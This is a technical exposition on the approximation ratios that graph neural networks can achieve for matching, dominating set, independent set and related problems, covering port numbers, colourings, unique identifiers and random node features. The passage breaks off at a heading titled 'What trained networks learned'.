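A graph network produces outputs at nodes, so it needs a convention for selecting edges. Sato and colleagues have each node output a list of Δ zeros and ones, with one entry for each port. An edge belongs to the solution if both its endpoints output 1 for it. In the textbook's numbering of the four-node graph, port 3 of a leads to port 1 of d, so the network selects edge ad if the third entry at a and the first entry at d are both 1.

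On a symmetric cycle, all nodes output the same pair (x₁, x₂). Every edge has port 1 at one end and port 2 at the other, so the network selects an edge exactly when x₁ = x₂ = 1, and therefore selects all the edges or none. Selecting all of them does not give a matching, because two edges meet at every node, so the network has to return the empty matching. A cycle of n nodes has a matching of n/2 edges if n is even, so no finite ratio is possible. Edge directions do not help, since they may all point clockwise.

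On the complete graph with four nodes, by contrast, a network can find a maximum matching even though all the nodes look alike. If every node outputs (1, 0, 0), the network selects edges pq and rs. Nodes that look alike can still have edges with different port numbers, which Suomela identifies as the main difference between edge problems and node problems in port-numbered networks.

He also proved that a node of odd degree can single out one of its edges. The two port numbers of an edge form its label pair. At any node, at most two edges can have the label pair {i, j}, one at port i and one at port j. The node discards any two edges that share a label pair. Because its degree is odd, at least one edge remains, and it picks the one with the lowest port number.

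For any i and j, the picked edges that lead from port i of the node that picked them to port j of the other node form a matching. An algorithm can therefore go through all Δ² pairs (i, j) and add every picked edge whose endpoints are both still unmatched. At the end, each odd-degree node is matched or has a matched neighbour.

If all n nodes have odd degree, this gives a finite ratio for maximum matching. The two endpoints of a selected edge have at most 2(Δ − 1) other neighbours in total, so each selected edge accounts for at most 2Δ nodes. The matching therefore has at least n/(2Δ) edges. No matching has more than n/2 edges, so the ratio is at most Δ. Approximating maximum matching is therefore impossible only because the input may contain nodes of even degree.

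Port numbers are essential here. Without them, a network could still label each edge by comparing the vectors of its endpoints. But all six edges of the complete graph with four nodes would get the same label, so the only matching the network could output would again be empty.

### Independent sets

On a symmetric cycle of n nodes, all nodes produce the same output, so the only independent set a network can select is the empty one. The largest independent set has n/2 nodes if n is even, so no finite approximation ratio is possible for this problem either.

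Odd degrees do not help with independent set. On the cube with the numbering above, the network selects no corners, although four of the eight corners form an independent set.

### Covering a graph with edges

One layer is enough to achieve the best possible ratio for edge cover, which is 2. Every node selects the edge at its port 1, which gives at most n edges. A node also selects any edge that has port 1 at the far end, which it learns in the first layer, so that both endpoints output 1. Any edge cover has at least n/2 edges, since an edge touches only two nodes, so the selection is at most twice the optimum. On a symmetric cycle of even length, any network has to select all n edges although n/2 would be enough, so no network can guarantee a better ratio.

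The same rule works for edge dominating set on graphs where all nodes have the same degree d. It selects at most n edges that together touch every node, so every edge shares an endpoint with a selected edge. The graph has nd/2 edges. Each edge dominates itself and at most 2(d − 1) others, so any edge dominating set has at least nd/(2(2d − 1)) edges. Dividing n by this number gives a ratio of at most 4 − 2/d.

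Suomela shows with a small graph that this is the best possible ratio when d is even. For d = 4, the graph has seven nodes, a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₃. Each a is a neighbour of each b, and two more edges join a₁ to a₂ and a₃ to a₄. Every other edge shares a node with one of these two, so they form an edge dominating set. All degrees are even, so we can number the ports along cycles in a way that makes the nodes look alike. The network must then select all the edges in at least one group of cycles. The cycles in a group together visit each node once, so the group contains seven edges. The ratio is therefore at least 7/2, which equals 4 − 2/4.

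If the degrees vary, selecting the edge at each node's port 1 can be much worse. On a star, every leaf has only one port, so the rule selects all Δ edges when one would be enough. Suomela's algorithm for this case first builds a matching from some of the edges that odd-degree nodes single out and some of the edges between nodes of different degrees. It then runs the proposal procedure used for vertex cover on the edges that the matching does not touch. The algorithm takes O(Δ²) rounds, and its ratio is always below 4.

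### Missing information or computational hardness?

Jack Edmonds published a polynomial-time algorithm for maximum matching in 1965, as Sato notes in the 2020 survey. Sato and colleagues mistakenly treat the problem as NP-hard, and infer that graph neural networks cannot solve it exactly unless P = NP, because the networks run in polynomial time. The theorem that no network can approximate maximum matching is still correct, because its proof uses only the symmetry of the cycle.

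A problem's computational hardness is a poor predictor of how well graph networks perform on it. The table compares the best ratio that a port-numbered network can guarantee for Δ = 4 with the ratios that simple or well-known centralised algorithms guarantee in polynomial time.

| Problem | Port-numbered network | Centralised algorithm | How the centralised algorithm works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominating set | 5 | about 2.28 | keep selecting the node that dominates the most new nodes |
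| Edge cover | 2 | 1 | take a maximum matching and add an edge for each unmatched node |
| Edge dominating set | 3.5 | 2 | take any maximal matching |
| Matching | none | 1 | Edmonds's algorithm |
| Independent set | none | 4 | add nodes one at a time until no more fit |

A graph network can achieve a ratio of 2 for vertex cover, which is NP-hard, but it can guarantee no approximation ratio for maximum matching, one of the easiest problems in the table for a centralised algorithm. For dominating set, the gap between the greedy algorithm in the first row and a graph network widens as the maximum degree Δ grows. The greedy algorithm has a ratio of at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(Δ + 1), which is about 5.2 for Δ = 100, whereas a network can guarantee only 101.

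All the centralised algorithms in the table make choices one at a time, and each choice can depend on earlier ones anywhere in the graph. In a graph neural network, the nodes choose simultaneously, each using only information about its own surroundings.

### What the ratios predict about ordinary graphs

A worst-case ratio describes the least favourable graph and port numbering, so networks with the same ratio may perform very differently in other cases. For dominating set, selecting every node has a ratio of Δ + 1. The following rule, which a set network can carry out in two layers, has the same ratio. Each node nominates the node with the highest degree among itself and its neighbours, or every such node if there is a tie, and every nominated node joins the set. The rule gives an optimal answer on a star, where it selects only the centre, and on the four-node graph, where it selects only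 a. On the six-node graph from the vertex cover example, it selects a, c and e, one more than the minimum. It selects every node only on graphs with a lot of symmetry, such as the complete graph.

That symmetry is common for multiset networks, which give every node the same output on any graph where all degrees are equal, including both of the carbon skeletons with 20 nodes of degree 3. On such a graph, the only independent set they can find is the empty one, and the only dominating set is the set of all nodes. But the smaller colour class of a weak 2-colouring is a dominating set with at most half the nodes. So when all nodes have degree 3, a multiset network's dominating set is between two and four times the minimum size, and the worst-case ratio of 4 is at most twice the actual ratio.

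For port-numbered networks, the worst case also requires an unlucky numbering. The complete graph on four nodes has 6⁴ = 1,296 numberings, of which only 24 make all the nodes look alike, so a random numbering has less than a 2% chance of doing so.

Matching is an even clearer example, because no network can guarantee any ratio on cycles, but one with no layers does reasonably well on average. In this network, every node outputs 1 at port 1 and 0 at its other ports, which selects the edges with port 1 at both ends. These edges always form a matching, because a node has only one port 1. On a cycle of n nodes with random port numbers, each edge has a 1 in 4 chance of being selected, so the matching has n/4 edges on average, which is half the maximum if n is even.

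Restricting the family of graphs can also improve the guarantee. *A Bibliography of Local Algorithms* (Suomela, 2014) lists an algorithm for dominating set on planar graphs that uses only port numbers and has a ratio of 636 regardless of the maximum degree Δ. This improves on selecting every node only if Δ is at least 636.

The guarantees are better for graphs whose shortest cycle has at least seven edges. For these, Lenzen and Wenning (2024) found a three-round algorithm that uses port numbers and has a ratio at most proportional to 1 + √f. Here f measures density. It is the largest number of edges per node that one can produce by deleting nodes and merging each of several non-overlapping clusters into a single node, where a cluster is a node and some of its neighbours. In planar graphs f is below 3. They also proved that no deterministic constant-round algorithm can improve on this ratio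 by more than a constant factor.

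## Do colours or unique identifiers as node features improve the ratios?

A weak 2-colouring, in which every node has a neighbour of the other colour, adds only one bit to each node's features, but it halves the best ratio for dominating set and makes it possible to approximate maximum matching. Unique identifiers bring almost no improvement, although they add many more bits. The table lists the ratios that port-numbered networks with a fixed number of layers can guarantee when their nodes also start with a colour.

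| Problem | No colours | Weak 2-colouring | Proper 2-colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum dominating set | Δ + 1 | (Δ + 1)/2 | (Δ + 1)/2 |
| Maximum matching | none | (Δ + 1)/2 | any ratio above 1 |
| Maximum independent set | none | none | Δ or better |

Åstrand and colleagues proved these results for local algorithms in 2010. Sato and colleagues applied the results in the first two rows to graph neural networks, since a colour is a feature with finitely many values. The last column applies only to bipartite graphs, because no other graph has a proper 2-colouring. For molecules, where Δ = 4, a weak 2-colouring improves the ratio for dominating set from 5 to 2.5, close to the centralised greedy algorithm's 2.28.

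### Dividing a graph into stars

One procedure gives the ratio (Δ + 1)/2 for both dominating set and matching by dividing the graph into stars, each with a centre and at least one leaf. First, every black node chooses a white neighbour as its parent. Then every white node that no black node chose picks a black neighbour as its parent. This produces a set of trees. Each tree has a white root whose children are the black nodes that chose it, and some of those black nodes have white children.

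Each tree then splits into stars according to its shape:

- If none of its black nodes has children, the tree is already a star.
- If some black nodes have children and others do not, those with children break away and become centres. The top node keeps the others as its leaves.
- If all the black nodes have children, they all become centres, and the top node joins one of them as a leaf.

On the six-node graph from the vertex cover example, a breadth-first search from a colours a and e black and the other nodes white. With the same port numbers, a chooses b and e chooses c. No node has chosen d or f, so d chooses a and f chooses e. Each tree has a single black node with a child, so the stars have centres a and e. The set {a, e} is a smallest dominating set. Taking one edge from each star, such as ab and ce, gives a matching of two edges, while the largest matching has three.

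A graph of n nodes divides into at most n/2 stars, because each star has at least two nodes. Any dominating set has at least n/(Δ + 1) nodes, so the centres are within a factor of (Δ + 1)/2 of the minimum. Each star has at most Δ + 1 nodes, so there are at least n/(Δ + 1) stars. No matching has more than n/2 edges, so taking one edge from each star gives a matching within the same factor of the maximum. Any division into stars gives this guarantee for both problems, although larger stars would be better for dominating set and smaller ones for matching. The procedure takes about five rounds, whatever Δ is.

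### Limits that remain with colours

The cube shows why colours cannot improve the ratio for dominating set any further. If its corners are coloured black and white so that neighbours differ, and the ports are numbered by direction as before, a network cannot tell corners of the same colour apart. It must therefore select all four corners of at least one colour, although two opposite corners form a dominating set. The ratio is at least 2, which is (Δ + 1)/2 for Δ = 3.

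For other values of Δ, the limit comes from a graph with Δ + 1 white nodes and Δ + 1 black nodes, where each white node is paired with a different black node and joined to all the other black nodes. Any such pair dominates the graph, but a network has to select at least Δ + 1 nodes. Since this colouring is proper, the limit applies to both kinds of 2-colouring.

For matching, a weak 2-colouring leaves more symmetry than a proper one. One example is a graph with Δ white cycles of four nodes each, where Δ is at least 3, and four black nodes, one for each position in a cycle. Each black node is joined to the white node at its position in every cycle. If the ports are numbered in the same direction around every cycle, a network cannot distinguish the four edges of a white cycle, so it cannot put any of them in a matching. Every edge it selects must therefore touch a black node, so it can select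 at most four edges. The largest matching has 2(Δ + 1) edges, so the ratio is at least (Δ + 1)/2.

A weak 2-colouring does not improve the ratio for independent set. In decaprismane, we can colour one of the two rings of ten carbon atoms black and the other white. This is a weak 2-colouring because every atom has a neighbour in the other ring. But the atoms within a ring can still look identical to the network, so if it selected one, it would also have to select that atom's neighbours in the ring. It can therefore only return the empty set, although ten of the atoms form an independent set. The same example shows that the ratio for vertex cover remains 2 when Δ is at least 3, because the network has to select all 20 atoms when ten are enough.

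With a proper 2-colouring, a network can select all the white nodes and any black nodes without neighbours. Every other black node in a largest independent set has a white neighbour outside that set, and each white node has at most Δ black neighbours. The selection is therefore within a factor of Δ of the maximum.

### Near-optimal matchings in bipartite graphs

Given a proper 2-colouring, a network can find matchings as close to the maximum as we like. The algorithm looks for augmenting paths, which start and end at unmatched nodes and alternate between edges outside the matching and edges inside it. Swapping the two kinds of edge along such a path enlarges the matching by one edge. Once no augmenting path with at most 2k − 1 edges remains, the ratio is at most 1 + 1/k.

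Suppose the nodes of a path p–q–r–s are black, white, black and white, and the matching contains only the edge qr. Node p is black and unmatched, so it starts a search by sending a message to q. White nodes forward the message along their matching edge, here to r, and black nodes forward it along all their non-matching edges, here to s. Since s is unmatched, the search has found an augmenting path. A reply travels back to p, and the edges pq and rs replace qr in the matching.

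On a larger graph, many searches run at once. A node that receives several messages keeps only one, which divides the searches into separate trees. A node that receives several replies also keeps only one, which leaves one path per tree, so the network can change the matching along all these paths together. The algorithm handles the shortest paths first. It needs at most Δ(Δ − 1)ⁱ⁻¹ repetitions to remove all augmenting paths with 2i − 1 edges, because a white node is an endpoint of at most that many such paths, and each repetition matches the other endpoint of at least one of them.

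The number of layers grows very fast as the ratio approaches 1. For Δ = 3, a ratio of 1.5 needs 63 layers and a ratio of 1.1 needs about 157,000, if sending the messages, returning the replies and changing the matching each take one round per edge of the path.

### More than two colours

Every graph has a proper colouring with Δ + 1 colours, which an ordinary program can find by going through the nodes in turn and giving each the first colour that none of its neighbours has. If the nodes start with a proper colouring in k colours, a network can find a maximal independent set in k − 1 rounds. All nodes of colour 1 join the set. In each following round, each node of the next colour joins unless one of its neighbours already has. Neighbours have different colours, so two neighbours never join in the same round.

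This method does not need port numbers or counting, so even a set network can use it. For molecules, five colours and four layers are enough. The independent set is within a factor of Δ of the largest, the same guarantee as for the centralised method that adds nodes one at a time. The result depends on the colouring. On the four-node graph, the network selects the optimal set {b, d} if b and d have colour 1, but only a if a has colour 1.

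With both colours and port numbers, the network can find a maximal matching. It processes the colours one at a time, and the unmatched nodes of the current colour propose through each of their ports in turn. An unmatched neighbour accepts one proposal. This gives a ratio of 2 for both maximum matching and minimum edge dominating set, including on non-bipartite graphs.

If edges that share a node always have different colours, a graph neural network can build a maximal matching by going through the edge colours. *Linear-in-Δ Lower Bounds in the LOCAL Model* notes that no constant-round algorithm can do this with unique identifiers instead. But edge colours do not help two nodes joined by a single edge choose different colours for themselves, which is trivial with identifiers.

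A feature can be useful even if it rarely differs between neighbours. Balliu, Hirvonen and colleagues (2018), in *Hardness of minimal symmetry breaking in distributed computing*, considered colourings in which every node has a node of a different colour within k steps. They proved that a local algorithm can convert such a colouring into a weak 2-colouring if k and the number of colours are fixed.

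In the conversion, each node finds the distance to the nearest node of a different colour and combines its own colour with whether that distance is odd or even. Every node then has a neighbour with a different combination, because the next node on the path to that nearest node is either one step closer or already has a different colour. Each node marks an edge to one such neighbour. The combinations properly colour the graph formed by the marked edges, so the network can find a maximal independent set of that graph by processing one combination at a time. It colours the nodes in this set black and the others white.

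Node degrees can serve the same purpose as colours. If every node has a node of different degree within k steps, a port-numbered network can guarantee a ratio of (Δ + 1)/2 for dominating set without added features.

### What unique identifiers can improve

With unique identifiers, no two nodes have the same local view, so the symmetry proofs no longer work. Göös and colleagues nevertheless proved that identifiers hardly improve the ratios. Their theorem has three conditions:

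- A solution is a set of nodes or a set of edges, and the aim is to make it as small or as large as possible.
- A local algorithm with port numbers and edge directions can check whether a set is a valid solution.
- The graphs have bounded degree, and the family contains every lift of each of its graphs.

If a constant-round algorithm with identifiers achieves a ratio α on such a family, then so does a constant-round algorithm with only port numbers and edge directions. The theorem covers vertex cover, edge cover, dominating set, edge dominating set, matching and independent set. A version for connected graphs also holds if the family contains no trees.

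The theorem also applies to graph networks with identifiers as node features, since each layer is a round. It allows edge directions because identifiers can provide them, with each edge pointing towards the larger identifier. Identifiers therefore improve the ratio for dominating set from Δ + 1 to Δ when Δ is odd, but they improve none of the other ratios for these six problems. Before the theorem, researchers knew only that algorithms with identifiers could not achieve a ratio below 3 for edge dominating set. The theorem raised this limit to 4 − 2/Δ for even Δ, which is the best possible.

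### The proof on a long cycle

The proof has two steps, one for the order of the identifiers and one for their numerical values. Suppose a network has 10 layers and runs on a cycle whose nodes have the identifiers 1 to 1,000 in clockwise order. If the network uses only the order of the identifiers, node 500 receives only the information that they increase clockwise for ten steps on either side. The same is true of every node except the 20 nearest to where 1,000 meets 1, so the other 980 must all give the same output.

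An independent set cannot contain all 980 nodes, so it contains none of them, while the largest independent set has 500 nodes. A vertex cover must contain all 980, which gives a ratio of at least 1.96. As the cycle gets longer, the nodes near the join make up a smaller share of it, so the bound for vertex cover approaches 2.

A network can also use the numerical values of the identifiers. On this cycle, selecting the nodes with odd identifiers gives a largest independent set without any layers. This rule fails if all the identifiers are odd, but a network might follow a much more complicated rule. The second step shows that for every rule, we can choose identifiers whose numerical values don't help.

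With 10 layers, a node's output depends on 21 identifiers. If they increase clockwise, the output depends only on which 21 numbers they are, so the network in effect labels every set of 21 numbers "select" or "do not select". By Ramsey's theorem, any sufficiently large collection of numbers contains a large subset in which all sets of 21 have the same label. If we place the numbers of this subset round the cycle in increasing order, all nodes away from the point where the largest number meets the smallest again give the same output.

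The result holds even if the identifiers must be exactly 1 to n. Åstrand and colleagues describe a proof that applies Ramsey's theorem repeatedly to divide almost all the numbers into blocks that each have this property. Blocks of 320 numbers are enough to rule out a ratio of 2 for independent set with 10 layers. The 300 nodes away from the ends of a block give the same output, so none can join the set. This leaves at most 20 nodes per block that can join, or one in 16. On a long enough cycle, the leftover nodes also make up at most a sixteenth of the total. The independent set therefore contains at most n/8 nodes, while the largest possible one contains about n/2.

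"Long enough" here means astronomically long, because the sizes required by Ramsey's theorem grow extremely fast with the number of layers. On cycles of realistic length, identifiers can be much more useful because they allow a proper colouring in log\* n rounds, and log\* n is at most 5 for any graph a computer could store. The theorem shows only that no fixed number of layers gives a better ratio on graphs of every size.

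### From cycles to other graphs

On other graphs, it is harder to find an order that gives the nodes almost no information. A rectangular grid with opposite sides joined is one candidate. If we number the nodes of a large grid row by row, most have smaller numbers above and to the left, and larger numbers below and to the right. In a 6 by 6 grid, only 16 of the 36 nodes have the same ordered surroundings to a distance of one step, but this share approaches 1 as the grid grows. However, the grid contains many cycles of length 4, which a node can detect with identifiers but not with port numbers alone.

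Göös and colleagues used group theory to construct graphs that have the same kind of order but no short cycles. They then combined such a graph with an arbitrary input graph. Each node of the combined graph is a pair, with one node from each graph, and takes its place in the order from the constructed graph. The combined graph is a lift of the input graph, which is why the family has to contain all lifts. For almost all nodes of the combined graph, the port numbers and edge directions already determine the order of the nearby nodes, so an algorithm that uses the order gains almost nothing. Ramsey's theorem again rules out an advantage from the numerical values.

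### Exceptions to the theorem

The theorem does not apply to planar graphs, because their lifts need not be planar, and it does not cover randomised algorithms. Nor does it cover maximal edge packings, the fractional weights used for vertex cover, because these are not sets of nodes or edges. *Linear-in-Δ Lower Bounds in the LOCAL Model* gives a separate proof that identifiers give little advantage there either.

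Identifiers can help considerably when outputs may be arbitrarily long. One example is fractional colouring, which is like finding a short broadcasting schedule where every node gets one hour of airtime and neighbours never broadcast at the same time. *Distributed algorithms for fractional coloring* (2020) describes a deterministic solution that takes one round if the nodes know the full list of identifiers. The schedule has a slot for every possible ranking of the identifiers, and a node broadcasts in a slot if it ranks above all its neighbours. Each node has at most Δ neighbours, so it broadcasts in at least 1/(Δ + 1) of the slots, and Δ + 1 hours are enough. An earlier algorithm comes arbitrarily close to this length in one round without knowing the list. On a symmetric cycle without identifiers, all nodes would have to broadcast at the same times, which is not allowed.

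Identifiers can also help nodes recognise a property of the whole graph. One node answering no is enough to reject the graph, so the nodes don't need to break symmetry. *On the Impact of Identifiers on Local Decision* (Fraigniaud, Halldórsson and Korman, 2015) therefore conjectured that identifiers never help with this if each node can examine the structure of its surroundings. The paper proved the conjecture for every property that a graph keeps when nodes are deleted, and for all properties if the nodes know an upper bound on n.

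The conjecture first appeared at a conference in 2012, and *What can be decided locally without identifiers?* (Fraigniaud, Göös and colleagues, 2013) disproved it in general. The proof uses the fact that large identifiers can reveal that a graph is large. Suppose all identifiers are different positive whole numbers below n², and the input is a cycle of either 10 or 100 nodes. In the longer cycle, the 100 identifiers cannot all be below 100, so at least one node has an identifier of at least 100 and can determine that it is in the longer cycle. A two-layer network without identifiers cannot distinguish the two cycles. The user of a graph network could avoid this problem by supplying n as a feature.

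### Why colours help more than identifiers

Colours and identifiers can give different results, even though a weak 2-colouring is easy to compute, because the colours can contain information about distant parts of the graph. Sato and colleagues compute the colouring with a breadth-first search of the whole graph. The search gives the first node one colour and each newly reached node the opposite colour to the node it was reached from. On a cycle of 1,000 nodes, the colour of the node farthest from the starting point depends on a path of 500 steps, which a network with 10 layers cannot follow. Arbitrary identifiers distinguish the nodes but need not contain any such information.

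A network cannot compute the missing colour from identifiers in a fixed number of layers. Balliu and colleagues proved this for trees in which all nodes except the leaves have the same even degree. Finding a weak 2-colouring in the interior of such a tree takes a number of rounds proportional to log\* n, even if the identifiers are the numbers 1 to n and the nodes can use random bits. If all degrees are odd, identifiers are enough to find a weak 2-colouring in a constant number of rounds, and the ratio for dominating set is again (Δ + 1)/2.

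Identifiers are themselves a proper colouring, but with n colours. Finding a maximal independent set by going through a million colours would take almost a million rounds, so having fewer colours helps, as long as nearby nodes still have different colours.

Rozhoň shows that colours can also replace identifiers. A local algorithm never compares identifiers from distant parts of the graph, so distant nodes can share one. Suppose Δ = 3, the algorithm takes two rounds, and checking a solution requires looking one step away. Then only nodes at most six steps apart need different labels. A node has at most 189 others within that distance, so 190 colours are enough. If the algorithm produced an invalid solution with these colours, we could keep the colours around the error and relabel the other nodes so that all identifiers were unique, and the algorithm would still fail.

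A precomputed feature can contain part or all of the solution. After finding a weak 2-colouring, a user could count the nodes of each colour and swap the colours if necessary, so that black is the rarer one. The black nodes would then be a dominating set with at most half the nodes, and a network with no layers could achieve the ratio (Δ + 1)/2 by copying the colour to its output. A user could also compute a maximum matching with Edmonds's algorithm and mark its edges in the features. The ratio therefore describes the preprocessing and the network together. In Sato and colleagues' result, the network has to do more than in these examples, because it must succeed with every weak 2-colouring, including unhelpful ones.

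Many practical systems already use features computed from the whole graph, known as positional encodings. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (Soeteman, Benedikt and colleagues, 2026) lists encodings based on random walks, small substructures and eigenvectors. For an even cycle, one eigenvector of the Laplacian matrix alternates between +1 and −1 round the cycle, so it is a proper 2-colouring.

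### Networks whose answers may not depend on the identifiers

Soeteman and colleagues study a different use of identifiers. Each node gets a distinct real number as its identifier, and the network computes the answer to a yes-or-no question about that node, such as whether it lies on a triangle. An output above 0 means yes. The answer may depend only on the graph, so it must be the same for every choice of identifiers. They call a network with this property key-invariant.

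Identifiers let these networks compute some properties that they otherwise could not. For example, without identifiers or degrees as features, a network with maximum aggregation cannot generally distinguish a node with one neighbour from a node with several. With identifiers, it can subtract the smallest identifier among the neighbours from the largest. The difference is positive exactly when the node has at least two neighbours, whatever the identifiers are.

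Networks with sum aggregation can use identifiers to check whether two walks end at different nodes. For example, a triangle with one red node and a six-cycle with two opposite red nodes look the same to a network without identifiers, because the six-cycle is a lift of the triangle. In both graphs, each node that is not red has one red neighbour and exactly one two-step walk to a red node. The one-step and two-step walks lead to the same red node in the triangle, but to different ones in the six-cycle. The network collects the identifier of the red node each walk reaches, squashes both identifiers into the range from 0 to 1, and outputs their absolute difference, which is 0 in the triangle and positive in the six-cycle.

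These networks cannot answer the opposite question, whether both routes reach the same node, if their update functions are continuous. Suppose a network answers yes in the triangle, meaning its output there is positive. Each node of the triangle corresponds to two nodes of the six-cycle, and we can give those two nodes almost the same identifier. By continuity, the output in the six-cycle is then also positive. Since the network must give the same answer for all identifiers, it wrongly answers yes in the six-cycle whatever the identifiers are. For the same reason, no such network can determine whether a node lies on a triangle.

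Under a stricter rule, where yes requires an output above 0 and no requires one below 0, the continuity argument works in both directions. Key-invariant networks with continuous updates can then answer only the questions they could answer without identifiers. If yes requires an output of at least 1 and no requires one of at most 0, we can even replace all identifiers with 0 without changing any answer.

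These limits depend on identifiers that can be arbitrarily close together. If any two identifiers differ by at least some fixed amount, as whole numbers do, sum networks with continuous updates can compute every node property that depends only on the node's surroundings within a fixed distance, even under the strictest rule. With discontinuous updates, sum networks can do this for any real identifiers. Networks with maximum aggregation remain weaker, since they cannot determine whether a node has an even number of neighbours when degrees are unlimited. It is not known whether arbitrary real identifiers add any power to sum networks with ordinary ReLU layers. For one class of networks with maximum aggregation, Soeteman and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a network is key-invariant.

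Each of these questions has a single correct answer at every node, whereas a graph problem usually has many solutions. To find a maximal independent set on a cycle, a network has to output one of several equally good solutions, and which one it outputs must depend on the identifiers. A key-invariant network cannot do this, because all nodes of a cycle have the same position in the graph and so get the same answer, however many layers the network has.

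However, key-invariant networks can use identifiers to find better solutions on graphs without symmetry, such as the Frucht graph. A multiset network has to put all 12 of that graph's nodes in its vertex cover. A key-invariant sum network with whole-number identifiers and enough layers can recognise each node's position in the graph and select a smallest vertex cover.

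## Do random node features improve the ratios?

Random node features bring the ratios for dominating set and matching close to those of the best polynomial-time algorithms, and they let a network approximate maximum independent set without a colouring. For vertex cover, the best ratio that holds for all degrees is still 2. We draw a random value independently for each node and add it to the node's features before the first layer, so the network's output depends on chance.

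### Breaking ties

Suppose each node on a symmetric cycle joins the independent set if its random value is higher than both its neighbours' values. Two neighbours can never both join. Each of three consecutive nodes is equally likely to have the highest value, so every node joins with probability 1/3. The set has n/3 nodes on average, while the largest independent set has n/2 if n is even. Without random values, a network can only return the empty set. Under the same rule on any graph, a node of degree k joins with probability 1/(k + 1), so the set has at least n/(Δ + 1) nodes on average, which is within a factor of Δ + 1 of the maximum.

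Because the graph is symmetric, all nodes of the cycle have the same chance of joining, but only some join in any one run, and another run may select a different set. This variation is harmless in a graph problem, because we can run the network several times and keep the best valid answer. As with port numbers, it is a defect when there is only one correct answer. Averaging the output over many runs reduces the randomness but also restores the ties, because every node of the cycle then has an average output of 1/3.

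With more layers, a network can find a vertex cover close to the smallest one on a long cycle. A node is a marker if its random value is the highest within k steps. The markers divide the cycle into segments, and each node in a segment counts its distance from the end marker with the higher value. The markers and all nodes at even distances join the cover. At most one node in k + 1 is a marker, so the ratio is at most 1 + 1/(k + 1), or 1.1 for k = 9. A few segments are too long for the network to reach both ends, so all their nodes join the cover, but adding layers makes such segments as rare as we like. Without random values, the best ratio on cycles is 2, even with unique identifiers.

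### Why random values can do more than identifiers

A guarantee for identifiers must hold for every labelling. If the identifiers 1 to 1,000 run clockwise round a cycle, the rule that selects nodes with higher values than their neighbours selects only node 1,000. With random values, it selects 333 nodes on average. The proof that identifiers hardly help uses labellings in which the identifiers rise in the same direction around almost every node. For a network with 10 layers, 21 consecutive nodes would have to be in increasing order. The probability that random values are in that order at a given place is 1/21!, or about 2 in 10²⁰.

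The graph has to be fixed before we draw the values, because someone who saw the values first could arrange the nodes in increasing order and make the rule fail. For the same reason, randomly shuffling a given set of identifiers makes them about as useful as random values.

If random features come from a finite set, a fixed number of layers cannot reliably find a maximal independent set, which has to be correct everywhere. A long enough cycle almost certainly contains a stretch of nodes with the same value, and the nodes in the middle of that stretch may all give the same output. Naor and Stockmeyer proved more generally that if no constant-round algorithm with identifiers can solve a locally checkable problem of this kind, random bits do not make it solvable in a constant number of rounds. These local failures matter less for approximation because a few unnecessary nodes in a cover hardly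 change its ratio.

### Greedy algorithms in random order

Nguyen and Onak showed in 2008 how a node can compute its part of a greedy algorithm's solution without following the whole run. Their method goes through the nodes in a random order. According to Alon's *On constant time approximation of parameters of bounded degree graphs* (2010), the method's basic tool is an estimate of the size of a maximal independent set.

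Suppose the nodes of a six-cycle draw these values:

| Node | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random value | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.90 |

The greedy algorithm goes through the nodes in increasing order of value and adds each one unless a neighbour is already in the set. Node 5 comes after node 0, so whether node 0 joins depends only on whether node 1 does. Node 2 joins because both its neighbours have higher values, which keeps node 1 out, so node 0 joins. The complete set is {0, 2, 4}.

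Each question leads to a node with a lower value, so a chain of questions follows a path along which the values fall. The t + 1 nodes on a path with t edges have values in falling order with probability 1/(t + 1)!. If Δ = 3, at most 3·2ᵗ⁻¹ paths of this length start at any node. For t = 8, the average number of falling paths per node is at most 384/362,880, so at most about one node in a thousand needs information from more than eight steps away. This bound does not depend on the size of the graph.

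For dominating set, the greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the node that dominates the most new nodes, using the random values to break ties. It adds nodes that dominate Δ + 1 new nodes first, then those that dominate Δ, and so on. Two nodes can dominate the same new node only if they are at most two steps apart, so each question now concerns nodes within two steps.

On the six-node graph from the vertex cover example, a and c each dominate four nodes. If a has the lower value, it joins first, and either e or f then dominates both remaining nodes, which gives a smallest dominating set of two nodes. If c joins first, d and f remain, and no single node dominates both, so the set has three nodes. Each case has probability 1/2, so the average size is 2.5. On the complete graph with four nodes, where a port-numbered network may have to select every node, the node with the lowest value joins and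 dominates all four, so the algorithm stops.

For matching, the greedy algorithm goes through augmenting paths from shortest to longest. It orders paths of the same length by the values of their nodes, and skips any path that shares a node with one it has already used at that length. This algorithm works on all graphs of bounded degree, while the colour-based algorithm for near-optimal matchings works only on bipartite graphs. Random values help because they let a node detect when a walk revisits a node.

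### Guarantees for networks with random values

Sato, Yamada and Kashima (2020), in *Random Features Strengthen Graph Neural Networks*, turn these greedy algorithms into graph networks. Their architecture, rGIN, is an ordinary GIN that receives a fresh random value at every node each time it runs. They prove that for every Δ and every ε > 0, suitable weights exist with which rGIN achieves these ratios with high probability:

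- H(Δ + 1) + ε for minimum dominating set, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k
- 1 + ε for maximum matching.

The same weights work on graphs of every size. For molecules, where Δ = 4, the ratio for dominating set is about 2.28. This matches the centralised greedy algorithm and is less than half the ratio with port numbers alone. The best polynomial-time ratio that Sato and colleagues cite is H(Δ + 1) − 1/2, or about 1.78.

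The random values can repeat within the graph, as long as no value has a probability above some small constant p. The number of possible values can therefore stay fixed as the graph grows. If a node shares its value with another node within reach of the network's layers, a final step overrides the network's output by putting that node in the dominating set or keeping its edges out of the matching. Adding nodes to a dominating set or removing edges from a matching never makes it invalid, so chance affects the solution's size but not its validity.

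To see how rare failures must be, suppose that on average a share δ of the nodes join the dominating set only because of a repeated value or a chain of questions that is too long. The smallest dominating set has at least n/(Δ + 1) nodes. By Markov's inequality, the probability that failures add more than ε times this minimum is at most δ(Δ + 1)/ε. For Δ = 3 and ε = 0.1, an average of one failure per 4,000 nodes keeps this probability at or below 1%. The probability is much lower on large graphs, because failures in distant places are independent and so their total stays close to its average.

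Random values also let a network recognise structures that a multiset network cannot. Three steps round a triangle return a node's own value to it, but three steps round a six-cycle lead to the opposite node, which usually has a different value. Sato and colleagues prove that rGIN can, with high probability, recognise any set of structures within a fixed distance of a node. For example, it could test whether an atom belongs to a particular chemical group.

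### What trained networks learned

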